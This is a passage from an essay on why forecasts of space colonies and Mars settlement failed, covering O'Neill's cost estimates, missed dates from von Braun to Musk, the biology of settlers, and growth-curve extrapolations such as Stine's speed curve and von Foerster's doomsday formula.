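The number of flights explains much of the difference. NASA had justified the Shuttle to the White House on the basis of 50 missions a year, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The most it flew in a year was nine, in 1985. NASA had expected to prepare a returned orbiter for its next launch in 10 working days, but by the end of 1985 the average was 67 days. The agency had to pay for its staff and facilities whether or not anything flew. In 1987, after the Challenger disaster, it spent $9.4 billion in 2010 dollars on the program without launching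 once. NASA had predicted the Shuttle's development cost fairly well, exceeding it by only 15 percent, but badly underestimated the cost of operating it.

O'Neill might have done better than the Shuttle's average, because a colony program would have needed many more flights and he wanted a simpler freight rocket that used the same engines. But even in 1997, when NASA flew eight times on a fairly small budget, launches cost about $1,900 a pound in 1972 dollars, more than four times his figure and still only to low orbit. The delay would have been as damaging as the price. In a detailed critique named after O'Neill's book, *The High Frontier*, the physicist Casey Handmer (2018) notes that O'Neill's group got the minimum investment down to 250 Shuttle launches, which people in 1976 expected to take about five years. At nine a year, they would have taken 28 years.

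In March 1972 NASA claimed that the Shuttle would save $5.2 billion compared with existing rockets if it flew 581 times by 1990. A year later it raised the number of flights to 779 and the savings to $16 billion. *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973), which the General Accounting Office prepared for Congress, points out that NASA would have to spread its investment over however many flights took place, and that this number might be more uncertain than the costs of the rockets. The auditors also questioned NASA's assumption that it would lose no more than one vehicle in the first 1,000 flights, and NASA went on to lose two in 135.

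O'Neill got his optimistic launch price from NASA and Princeton specialists, who worked it out at a meeting he held in May 1974, starting from the Shuttle's engines. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, by a group at MIT, took much the same approach, and its costs depend on NASA's plan for 582 other Shuttle flights by five orbiters, or about 117 per vehicle. The five orbiters that reached space averaged 27. This case fits very well with Nordmann's account of large projects, in which experts have to trust figures from outside their own field. O'Neill was careful about the strength of his cables and judged some other technologies well. The Space Review's *Looking up from 1977 and 2005* (2005) credits him with expecting cheap personal computers and doubting that cheap fusion power would arrive. But the most important number in his budget came from an agency that was trying to sell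 the Shuttle. For a forecast about AI, it is similarly useful to check which numbers came from a company with something to sell.

The estimates had begun to rise long before the Shuttle flew. In *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth*, his testimony to Fuqua's subcommittee, O'Neill (1975) called his own figure "spartan". NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had estimated $200 billion, then $140 billion after dropping some unnecessary rockets. Marshall's engineers included nitrogen in the air, regular crew changes and much heavier power plants. O'Neill settled on $100 billion, give or take $50 billion, about three times what he had published ten months earlier.

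### Something to sell

A $100 billion colony needed a customer, and O'Neill had not really identified one in his 1974 article. His main economic argument was that the first colony would make the second much cheaper, which would benefit only someone who wanted a second colony. He also mentioned strong crystals and titanium products but did not estimate how much of either anyone would buy.

By 1975 O'Neill had a better answer, which was to have the colonists build solar power satellites. The engineer Peter Glaser had proposed these in 1968. They would collect solar energy and beam it down as microwaves, which ground stations would turn back into electricity. *Electricity from Space* (2016) explains that satellites in a high enough orbit would pass through Earth's shadow for only a few minutes a year. O'Neill conceded that satellites launched from Earth looked "only marginal" as a business,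 so his colonists would build them from lunar material, two a year for each colony of 10,000 people. In his main scenario the benefits were 2.7 times the costs, and by 1976 he was saying that the program could repay the entire investment, with 10 percent interest, in 24 years.

He also reported that raising the interest rate from 10 to 13 percent would bring the benefits down to about the level of the costs, and that stretching out the program would be "disastrous". *Space Settlements*, the report of NASA's summer study, gave a less favorable estimate to begin with, putting the ratio of benefits to costs at 1.02 at a discount rate of 10 percent and 1.5 at 8 percent. The study's participants had assumed that freight to L5 would cost $800 a kilogram, less than a tenth of what the Shuttle would charge in practice for reaching low orbit. So even at launch prices that nobody came near, the colonies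 would only roughly break even on NASA's figures.

The deeper problem was that sunlight is also free on the ground. Above the atmosphere it delivers a constant 1.36 kilowatts or so per square meter. A sunny desert gets about 0.3 kilowatts, averaged over day, night and the seasons, so space gets about 4.5 times as much. In 1976 O'Neill claimed it was 10 times as much, more than twice the real figure, even compared with the clearest parts of Arizona and New Mexico. Handmer puts it at only about 3 times.

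O'Neill cited tests in which 54 percent of the energy survived transmission. At that rate, a collector in orbit would supply about 2.4 times (4.5 × 0.54) as much electricity as the same collector in a desert. The extra electricity would have to cover the cost of the transmitter, the receiving station, repairs and the other expenses of working in space. Handmer estimates that a day of one person's work costs about $4 million in space and $400 on Earth, a ratio of 10,000. The ratio would surely fall in a town of 10,000 people, but it would have to fall almost to 1 for the extra electricity to cover the costs.

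Using lunar material reduces freight costs, but the colonists still have to turn it into power stations. O'Neill assumed that each colonist would produce 13 to 25 tons of finished equipment a year, about the same as a worker in heavy industry on Earth, who has suppliers, spare parts and specialist factories within reach. Handmer doubts that a town that processes its own metal could be even nearly self-sufficient with fewer than 10,000 people, and he suggests a million for full independence. If the small colony were only half as productive as O'Neill assumed, that alone would use up most of the 2.4.

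Cheaper solar panels made the prospects worse still, even though the satellites could use them too. If a panel costs $100 and desert land is free, a panel in orbit is worth $240, because it does the work of 2.4 panels on the ground. That leaves $140 to put it in orbit and bring the power down. If the price of panels falls to $20, the one in orbit is worth $48, which leaves only $28. In recent decades the solar capacity that a dollar buys has doubled about every five to seven years. At one doubling every six years, the price of panels falls to one-sixteenth over the 24 years that O'Neill needed to repay his investors.

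Some of this is hindsight. In 1975 solar power on the ground was too expensive to compete, and there was no cheap way to store it for the night, whereas the satellites would have generated power day and night. O'Neill was mainly trying to undersell nuclear power and oil, two years after the Arab oil embargo. Energy use had been growing by 7 percent a year, enough to double every decade. Growth slowed soon afterwards, but planners who expected it to continue had reason to look for enormous new sources. Even then, someone who wanted cheap solar power could have seen that research on ground-based collectors would produce results sooner and cost far less. From 1948 to 2018 the US government spent about $29 billion on research into renewable energy of every kind, less than a third of O'Neill's middle estimate for one colony.

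According to Handmer, by 2018 SpaceX charged about $2,000 a kilogram to low orbit, a tenth of the usual price for most of the previous thirty years. That is still twenty times the $100 that O'Neill had hoped for by then, so it isn't a full test of his plan. But the tenfold fall in price has led to thousands of communications satellites and no colony, which is some evidence that the lack of a product, as well as the Shuttle, held back the colonies.

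### Asimov's visitor

In July 1976 National Geographic, which had more than six million subscribers, marked the American bicentennial with an article by Isaac Asimov about a visit to a space colony in 2026. The Space Review's *Yesterday's Future* (2026) looks back at the article. The colony is a wheel nearly 1,800 meters across at L5, and 10,000 people live there, including a thousand children. The director shows the visitor the farms, offers him a rabbit hot dog and a goat-milk shake, and explains that the streets curve back and forth so that nobody becomes disoriented. Power satellites are already "old news", and the newest industries make crystals and microcomputer circuits. Asimov wrote the piece as fiction but meant it as a realistic possibility, though he didn't say who had paid for the colony.

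The Space Review concludes that the idea failed mainly because people did not like it. Asimov described a job and a bed in a space colony but gave readers no reason to think life would be better there than on Earth. The movement never grew beyond a few thousand enthusiasts.

O'Neill had evidence of public support. His mail ran 100 to 1 in favor. In Tucson, volunteers spent a week publicizing the project and then telephoned a random sample of residents. They reported that 45 percent had heard of it and two-thirds of those favored it, or 30 percent of the city. Both figures are weak evidence, because people who dislike an idea seldom write to its inventor, and it is easy to favor a colony when nobody has asked for the money. The Space Review's explanation is not quite right either, because a colony for 10,000 people needs only 10,000 volunteers, and O'Neill could probably have found them among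 his correspondents. He also needed many millions of other people to pay for a place where they would never live, and the price of electricity mattered more to them than the colony's food.

His defenders blame the Shuttle and the politicians, and the Columbia board partly supports them on the Shuttle. In 1971 the White House budget office limited NASA to about $5 billion for development, which forced the agency to give up a fully reusable vehicle. It chose solid boosters largely because they were cheaper to develop, although it expected them to cost more to operate. More development money might have made launches cheaper. But the board thought that many of the promises made for the Shuttle could never have been kept, and NASA's summer study had found that the colonies would barely pay even if those promises were kept.

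Other defenders hold that the plan is as good as it ever was. Fourmilab's review of O'Neill's book argues that expansion into space could begin within a decade of a developed society committing to it, just as it could have in 1976. *Critique of A City on Mars* (2024), published in the National Space Society's journal, predicts that people will settle space because most of the resources are there. The first claim may well be true, but like O'Neill's it depends on a society making that commitment, and the review gives no reason why one would. The second overlooks the cost of getting at those resources; nobody mines Earth's core, for example, even though it holds most of the planet's gold.

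Handmer would like to see cities in space but accepts that they will lose money. He thinks a national government could afford them, as it affords weapons, at around $10 billion a year for fifty years if launches become about a hundred times cheaper than they were in 2018. That position is coherent, and it treats a colony as something a country buys because it wants one rather than as an investment.

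In the 1970s Congress did not want a space colony enough to pay for one. Fuqua's subcommittee called orbital colonies "potentially feasible" and recommended raising the space budget by at least a quarter, but no colony program followed. The astronaut Phil Chapman, who knew O'Neill, remembered another hearing at which the chairman warmly thanked O'Neill for his testimony, which had persuaded him that an item he was considering for space colonization in NASA's budget could wait a century or two.

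## Missed dates for settling the Moon and Mars

The government had never promised to build O'Neill's colonies, so Congress broke no commitment by putting them off. Plans for the Moon and Mars go back further and had stronger sponsors, including the US Army, NASA and several presidential advisers. Most of these plans were for expeditions or temporary outposts, and only a few were for permanent settlements, so not every missed date counts as a failed prediction about colonies.

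| Plan | Promise | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Braun, *The Mars Project* (1952) | 70 people to Mars, no firm date | A government pays for 950 ferry flights | Nobody paid |
| US Army, Project Horizon (1959) | 12 men on the Moon by about 1966 | Priority like the Manhattan Project's | The government declined |
| Space Task Group (1969) | People on Mars in the 1980s | NASA's budget at least doubles | Nixon approved only the Shuttle |
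| National Commission on Space (1986) | The Moon by 2005, Mars by 2015 | Decades of rising budgets | No president adopted it |
| Space Exploration Initiative (1989) | Back to the Moon to stay, Mars by 2019 | About $500 billion | Congress refused the money |
| Mars One (2012) | Four settlers on Mars in 2023 | $6 billion, largely from broadcasting | Bankrupt in 2019 |
| Elon Musk (2011 to 2026) | People on Mars in 2021 at best, now 2031 | SpaceX finishes its rocket | Nobody has left for Mars |

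### From von Braun to Mars One

Wernher von Braun, who built the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany and later the Saturn V Moon rocket for NASA, worked out a Mars expedition in 1948 and published it in 1952. Ten ships would carry 70 people, and ferry rockets would make 950 flights to assemble and fuel the ships in Earth orbit. He wanted to show that ordinary rocket fuels were good enough. He was much more careful about predicting when people would go. In Collier's magazine in 1954, he wrote that he was sure they would reach Mars but that they would not be ready for a century or more, so his forecast still has at least 28 years to run. He was wrong to assume that the crew could land in winged gliders. In 1965 the Mariner 4 probe found that the air pressure on Mars is less than 1 percent of Earth's, far too low for them.

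The armed forces planned to move faster. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, describes Project Horizon, an Army plan of more than 400 pages for a moon base with a nuclear reactor and equipment for extracting oxygen and water. Under the plan, construction could begin in 1964 and take as little as two years. The Army put the cost at about $6 billion, less than a quarter of what Apollo eventually cost. In 1961 the Air Force proposed Lunex, a base for 21 people in 1968. The Army warned that the Soviets might get to the Moon first and keep Americans out. But Earth remained the cheapest place from which to launch nuclear weapons, so submarines could do any military job a moon base could do for less money, and in 1967 the Outer Space Treaty banned military bases on the Moon.

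Emboldened by Apollo 11, von Braun told the Space Task Group two weeks after the landing that two nuclear-powered ships could leave for Mars on November 12, 1981. In fifteen years his estimate had dropped from a century to twelve years. The group, a committee under Vice President Spiro Agnew that was planning NASA's future, offered President Nixon a Mars landing in 1983, in 1986 or later, and its report gave 1981 as the earliest possible year. Nixon replied in March 1970 that space would have to compete with other national priorities.

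Thomas Paine, who ran NASA in 1969 and had pushed for those dates, later chaired the National Commission on Space, whose members included O'Neill. Its 1986 report made settlements an explicit goal, but it came out four months after the Challenger disaster. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative, and the next year he set 2019 as the deadline for Mars. Neither plan led to a ship being built.

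Mars One, a Dutch venture, promised to send settlers to Mars on a one-way trip. Engineers at MIT simulated the plan in 2014 and found that the crops would make so much oxygen that the crew would have to vent air to avoid fires. Venting would use up their nitrogen, and the first settler would suffocate after about 68 days. Mars One is the easiest case in the table to score because it promised an actual settlement, named a year and set its own conditions, but it is also the least representative because no space agency backed it.

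### Musk's dates

Musk started SpaceX in 2002 partly because he was disappointed that earlier forecasts had failed. Distractify's *Elon Musk Has Swapped out a Mars Colony for a City* reports that he told Time in 2019 he had expected a moon base to follow Apollo 11, and people to be on their way to Jupiter's moons by then.

Elon Musk's dates for sending people to Mars have slipped repeatedly. In 2011 he told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX could put a person on Mars in ten years at best and fifteen to twenty at worst. In 2017 he aimed to send people in 2024, a date he called aspirational. In 2020 he was "highly confident" about 2026, in 2022 he suggested 2029, and in 2024 he hoped for 2028. In July 2026, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, he expected people on Mars within five years and thousands there within ten to twelve.

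Over fifteen years, Musk's best-case date moved from 2021 to 2031, and the predicted wait shrank from ten years to five. At that rate, the wait would reach zero in 2041. Two predictions are too few to establish a trend, but they give some reason to add a decade to his next one. He could still meet his worst-case date from 2011, which was 2031.

O'Neill needed Congress to act before his schedule could begin. Musk has less of an excuse for missing his dates, because he controls about 82 percent of the votes at SpaceX, which would build the ships. That figure comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June prospectus for its stock offering, which is much more cautious than Musk's own predictions. It warns that the timeline for a lunar economy and industry on other planets "may be difficult or impossible to determine", and lists passenger transport to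 the Moon and Mars among industries that don't exist today. Lawyers write such warnings to protect the company, so the warnings don't reveal what its engineers expect. Still, SpaceX gave investors no date for a colony, although Musk was giving dates again five weeks later.

SpaceX's board has promised Elon Musk a billion shares if the company reaches a series of market values and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. In *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, Gioino (2026) adds that traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave SpaceX less than a 20 percent chance of sending anyone to Mars by 2030. The Spectator estimates that moving a million people in 25 years, 100 to a ship, would take a launch every day, not counting launches for refueling. Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing for the job, has to refill its tanks in orbit from other Starships. If each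 passenger ship needs ten tankers, the total is 110,000 launches, or twelve a day. SpaceX had made about 650 orbital launches by March 2026.

In February 2026 Musk put the Moon first. Thirteen months earlier he had called it "a distraction", as Wall (2026) notes in *A city on the moon*. He now thought SpaceX could build a "self-growing" lunar city in less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. He had good reason, since ships can leave for the Moon every ten days but for Mars only every 26 months. In ten years, engineers would get about 365 chances to correct mistakes on the Moon and four or five on Mars. Musk also worried that a catastrophe on Earth might stop the supply ships before a colony could survive without them. By July he hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a moon base within ten years, a figure he admitted was rather outrageous, according to Folk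 (2026) in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*. Vesti.bg's *Те нямат семейства* gives his latest date for self-sustaining cities on Mars as 2045 to 2055.

According to The Space Review, there is little evidence that SpaceX is doing anything to build cities on Mars. That is a bit harsh, since the company spent $3 billion on developing Starship in 2025. But its capital spending that year was $12.7 billion on AI (including spending by xAI, which it bought in 2026) and only $3.8 billion on rockets and spacecraft.

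AI has also given Musk a possible answer to the question that defeated O'Neill, of what a colony could sell. He proposes building solar-powered AI satellites in lunar factories and launching them with a mass driver. SpaceX plans to start smaller, launching satellites from Earth as early as 2028. Its eventual goal of adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year would require lifting about a million metric tons annually, 135 times the total mass it had put in orbit by March 2026. Even if that business succeeds, satellites don't need a town of families nearby, and robots might run the factories.

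### Spaceflight in December 2026

About ten people are normally in space, seven on the International Space Station and three on China's Tiangong station, and all of them are due to return to Earth. Astronauts have occupied the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but nobody has settled anywhere off Earth.

In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, the first people to go there since 1972. NASA had planned to land the next crew, on Artemis III, and in 2019 Vice President Mike Pence set a 2024 deadline for the landing. Discover Magazine's *Major Changes to NASA's Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions* (2026) explains that Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit. In an October update, NASA (2026) confirmed that its crew will practice docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin in 2027, and that Artemis IV will attempt the landing in 2028.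 A landing that year would come nine years after Pence's announcement, one year more than the eight between President Kennedy's proposal and the first landing.

A base would come later. Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official, expects a long-term human presence on the Moon by the mid-2030s, according to MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year*. Glaze said, "This time go to stay," nearly repeating Bush's words from 1989.

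Rockets have improved a great deal. SpaceX lands and reuses the first stage of its Falcon 9, and had reflown one of them 34 times. It reports a success rate of more than 99 percent. Starship, which is meant to be fully reusable, first reached orbit in September 2026. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that on November 14 SpaceX caught the upper stage with the arms of its launch tower after a 22.5-hour flight. It was the first time a launch tower had caught a spacecraft returning from orbit.

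SpaceX lost the booster on the same flight, and The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) points out that the company has yet to demonstrate the in-orbit refueling that a Moon landing requires. Astronomy's *SpaceX launches Starship test flight 'lucky number 13'* cites outside experts who doubt that Starship's heat shield tiles will ever allow quick, cheap reuse.

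The price of reaching orbit has fallen by more than three-quarters. SpaceX compares a historical average of $18,500 a kilogram with the $2,700 NASA calculated for the original 2010 Falcon 9, but customers now pay more than that. At a recent list price of roughly $70 million, a Falcon 9 launch that recovers its booster and lifts 17 metric tons costs about $4,100 a kilogram.

SpaceX wants Starship to cut the historical average by 99 percent, to $185 a kilogram. To meet that target, a flight carrying 100 metric tons could cost no more than $18.5 million. As with the Shuttle, the price will depend on how often the rocket flies. Roulette and Wang reported for Reuters in May that the company had already spent more than $15 billion on development. Spread over 1,000 flights, that adds $15 million to each one, but over 10,000 flights it adds only $1.5 million.

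### The contest that paid for Apollo

Kennedy had little interest in space for its own sake. In a meeting he recorded in November 1962, he told NASA's administrator that the spending made sense only as a way to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. NASA's share of the federal budget reached 4.4 percent in 1966 and had fallen below 1 percent by 1975.

NASA's funding began to decline before anyone had landed on the Moon. The agency had finished much of the expensive construction, the Vietnam War was taking money, and the United States had pulled ahead of the Soviets in orbit. NASA stopped ordering Saturn V rockets in 1968 and canceled the last three planned landings in 1970. The pace of the 1960s had depended on an exceptional budget. At its 1966 share of federal spending, NASA would now receive about $300 billion a year, roughly twelve times its actual budget. Von Braun's 1981 date looked reasonable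 to anyone who took that pace as normal, because only eight years had separated the first human spaceflight from the first Moon landing.

NASA again has a rival, China, which aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, expects a close race, according to Boston 25 News' *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts*. The race may well get Artemis IV to the Moon, but it is less likely to lead to funding for decades of living there, because a country can win by landing first. Frank Rubio, one of the Artemis III crew, considers a lasting presence much harder than the "commuter flights" of Apollo.

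### Bodies and sealed greenhouses

In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue that rockets are the easier part of settling space. They began as enthusiasts but came to recommend that people wait, do several decades of research and then go in large numbers. Much of their case concerns how little is known about human bodies in space.

Radiation is the best understood problem. The Curiosity rover recorded about 1.8 millisieverts a day on its way to Mars and about 0.64 on the surface. NASA limits its astronauts to 600 millisieverts over a career. A six-month trip would use up about 324 of that, and an unshielded settler would reach the limit after some 430 days on the surface. Settlers could avoid this by burying their homes under a few meters of soil, but they would have to spend most of their lives underground.

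Low gravity has no such simple remedy. In weightlessness, astronauts who don't exercise lose 1 percent or more of the mineral in their hips and spine each month. Mars has 38 percent of Earth's gravity and the Moon has a sixth, and nobody knows whether either is enough to prevent this loss. Only the twelve men who walked on the Moon have lived in partial gravity, and none stayed much longer than three days. Musk's switch to the Moon shortens the supply line but makes this problem worse.

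A settlement also needs children, and no mammal has yet gone from conception to birth in space. Researchers have had encouraging results growing mouse embryos for a few days on the space station, but they don't know how a fetus or a child would develop in low gravity. To find out responsibly, they would have to raise several generations of animals in low gravity before any human family tried it, which would take years even with better rockets.

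Settlers would also need a nearly self-sustaining supply of air, water and food. The most ambitious test was Biosphere 2, a sealed glass and steel complex in Arizona that covers 1.27 hectares and held a small rainforest, an ocean with a coral reef, a desert and a farm. Eight people moved in on September 26, 1991 and stayed for two years. Oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent in sixteen months, leaving as little to breathe as at an altitude of 4,000 meters, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were consuming oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide, but the cause was hard to find at first because bare concrete absorbed the carbon dioxide.

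The crew grew about 83 percent of their food, were often hungry and lost about a sixth of their weight. Most of the vertebrate species and all the pollinating insects died out, while ants and cockroaches thrived. The crew split into two factions that hardly spoke to each other.

Biosphere 2's first crew of eight lived for two years mostly on what they grew, although the results are often treated as a fiasco. A second crew avoided the oxygen problem after workers had sealed the concrete, but its mission ended after six months because of a dispute over management. Two runs are very little evidence either way, and no one has repeated the experiment on that scale. The first crew went hungry with about 250 square meters of farmland per person, so at the same yields a million settlers would need more than 250 square kilometers of pressurized farmland.

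The Weinersmiths also question the main reason for going. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it does not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs, but Earth after an asteroid impact would still have air, water and normal gravity. A Mars colony would be a refuge only if it could survive without supplies from Earth, which the biology suggests is a long way off. Software has none of these bodily needs, so the failure to settle space is weaker evidence about AI to the extent that biology explains it.

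### If only the policy was wrong

Defenders of the old plans reply that the technology was within reach and that the planners misjudged only the politics. This is fairly persuasive for a visit to Mars. Apollo met its deadline when it had the money. In the 1990s the engineer Robert Zubrin proposed to reach Mars within ten years, using Martian air to make fuel for the return trip. He put the cost at $20 billion to $30 billion, a small fraction of the estimates for Bush's initiative. NASA's Perseverance rover has since tested part of that idea by making 122 grams of oxygen on Mars. The cost estimate is less convincing, given the Shuttle's record, but nobody has shown that the mission was impossible.

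Policy is a much weaker explanation for the missed settlement dates, because nobody in 1969 or 1989 knew whether people could have healthy children on Mars, and nobody knows now. Defenders of the predictions can blame some of that ignorance on policy too. In 2005 NASA canceled a large centrifuge for the space station that could have kept animals in partial gravity, and Japanese researchers have since had to work with mice in a smaller one. But if the research was never done, defenders can claim only that the technology might have been within reach.

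The same distinction also weakens the case of the confident skeptics. Adam Becker concludes that a large city on Mars probably isn't possible. The Space Review's *More Everything Forever* (2025), a review of Becker's book, objects that he confuses what can't be done now with what can never be done, and compares the task to building an F-35 fighter in 1925. This is a fair objection to the claim that such a city can never be built, but it doesn't support any particular date, since engineers in 1925 would also have been wrong to promise the F-35 by 1940.

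If policy caused the missed dates, the forecasts were still bad, because predicting that people would live on Mars by 2015 meant predicting budgets as well as engineering. If the engineering had a 90 percent chance of working and the funding a 10 percent chance of being approved, the plan had a 9 percent chance of success, and better engineering could have raised that only to 10 percent. The political risk was also known. Paine had seen Nixon turn down a Mars program in 1970, but sixteen years later he signed a report whose plan needed decades of rising budgets.

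## Growth curves extended to infinity

Von Braun arrived at his 1981 date for Mars by treating the pace of the 1960s as normal. G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, had already turned that kind of reasoning into a method. His 1961 *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* advised writers and research managers to plot past progress on a graph and continue the line, and his own line for speed went to infinity in 1982.

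### Stine's speed curve

Stine started with a walker at 4 miles an hour and a horse at about 30. Trains sped up from 10 miles an hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Airplanes sped up from 30 miles an hour in 1903 to 500 in the late 1930s, and passed the speed of sound in 1947. Each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then leveled off, but a faster kind always appeared, so the overall speed curve grew steeper.

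According to Stine, US Air Force researchers drew this curve in 1953 to persuade their service that spaceflight was near. They used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape speed soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and sent a probe past the Moon in January 1959. Stine told this story eight years after the event, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast printed in 1953.

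If the story is true, the curve beat most of the experts. An editor's introduction to Stine's essay recalls that shortly after Sputnik the director of the Fels Planetarium, I. M. Levitt, expected a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. Early in 1958 Look magazine pooled scientists' opinions and put the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Yuri Gagarin orbited Earth in April 1961. (Look tried again in January 1960 and got it right, with people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969.)

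So Stine had some reason to think that nearly everyone was too cautious. He wrote that most people expect progress to level off, scientists extend it at its present slope, and science fiction writers extend it exponentially. He considered even the exponential too slow. He expected "near-infinite speeds by 1982", perhaps sooner, and admitted that he had no idea how anyone would achieve them. He also thought that every other trend curve would go vertical before 2000. He predicted that anyone born after that year would live forever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun generates, which is roughly twenty trillion times what humanity uses today.

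The fastest people in history are the crew of Apollo 10, who entered the atmosphere at 24,791 miles an hour on May 26, 1969, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*. The Artemis II astronauts returned from the Moon in April 2026 at 24,664 miles an hour, according to NASA officials in Dawn's *Artemis astronaut describes charring on heat shield during crew’s fiery return* (2026). Their pilot, Victor Glover, reported seeing 29,839 on the capsule's screens, but that can hardly be right, because a capsule falling back from the Moon can't go much faster than escape speed, about 25,000 miles an hour. This is also why the record has stood for 57 years: nobody has gone farther than the Moon, and everyone who returns from there arrives at about the same speed. NASA expected Artemis II to break the record, as Felton explains in *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records, But Afterwards?*, but chose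 a gentler descent after the heat shield trouble on Artemis I.

The exponential curve that Stine thought too conservative would have failed as well. Between the train of 1905 and Apollo 10, the human speed record doubled about every eight and a half years. At that rate it would now be 2.7 million miles an hour, about a hundred times the actual record. The uncrewed Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 miles an hour in 2024 by falling toward the Sun, which is still less than a tenth of 1 percent of the speed of light. Physicists had known since 1905 that the speed of light is the limit, so the curve was certain to fail at some point.

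Life expectancy has kept rising, but far too slowly for people to live forever on Stine's terms, which require it to rise by at least a year every year. The world average rose from about 50 years in 1960 to 71 for men and 76 for women in 2025, or roughly four months per year.

### Exponentials, hyperbolas and S-curves

Stine noticed that his speed curve bent upward even on semi-logarithmic paper, where each step up the vertical scale multiplies the speed by the same factor and an exponential becomes a straight line. The speed record was therefore growing faster than exponentially. Some curves that grow this fast reach infinity in a finite time, which an exponential never does.

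Call the growing quantity x. If its growth is proportional to its size, then

dx/dt = ax, which gives x = x₀eᵃᵗ

where x₀ is the starting value and a is a constant. The doubling time is 0.69/a and never changes. At 1 percent a year, x doubles every 69 years for as long as the growth lasts, and on any date you name it is still finite.

Now suppose that growth is proportional to x squared:

dx/dt = ax²

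Here the percentage growth rate is itself proportional to x, so a quantity that is twice as large also grows twice as fast in percentage terms. To solve the equation, divide both sides by x². The left side is then the rate at which 1/x shrinks, and the right side is just a. So 1/x falls by the same amount every year and must hit zero on some date T:

1/x = a(T − t), or x = 1/(a(T − t))

In hyperbolic growth, x becomes infinite at a finite time T, when 1/x reaches zero. Each doubling takes half the time that remains before T. If T is a century away, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and infinitely many fit into the hundred years.

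Multiplying the right side of either equation by (1 − x/K), where K is the limit, gives an S-curve. While x is a small fraction of K, this factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and grow by about 1 percent in the first year.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
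| 20 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite | 28 |
| 110 | 3.00 | no value | 100 |

After 20 years the exponential and the hyperbola differ by about 2 percent. After 50 years a careful observer could tell them apart, but the hyperbola and its S-shaped version still differ by less than 2 percent, and few historical statistics are that accurate. Yet the hyperbola is about to become infinite, while the S-shaped curve will soon level off at 100. More data of the same kind would not help much until the slowdown had begun. To predict it earlier, an observer would have to know something about what causes the growth and what might interfere with it.

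### Doomsday on November 13, 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* about world population. They wrote that if the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. That day has just passed. Sada El-Balad's *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026) gives the United Nations estimate for July 2026 as 8.3 billion people.

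Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. More people can build better technology, which supports still more people, and so the growth rate might rise with population instead of falling. In the notation of Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, the model is dN/dt = a₀N¹⁺ᵏ, where N is the number of people and the best value of k is about 1. That is almost exactly the x² equation. Von Foerster and his students fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

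N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raised to the power 0.99 that is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.79 billion. The table sets the formula beside current UN estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
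| July 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

For three decades, the population was larger than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's bibliography of the debate lists two follow-ups in Science, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). According to Willms, the population was still ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it began to fall behind in about 1993. The two accounts differ little, since the formula and the UN both give about 5.6 billion for that time.

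The growth rate had started falling much earlier. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* puts the peak at 2.3 percent a year in 1963, when the formula required only about 1.6 percent. By 1987 the formula required 2.5 percent and the real rate was about 1.8. By 2020 it required 14 percent and the real rate was below 1. Someone who compared only the totals would have had no warning until the 1990s, because rapid growth in the 1960s had put the real population so far ahead of the formula that it took decades to fall behind.

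People began having fewer children. Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) describes the demographic transition, in which a country's population grows quickly and then stabilizes. Death rates fall first, while families are still large, and birth rates fall later. Worldwide fertility has halved, and Sada El-Balad puts it at 2.23 births per woman in 2026. The population is still growing because so many people are of childbearing age. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports a UN projection of 10.3 billion people in the 2080s.

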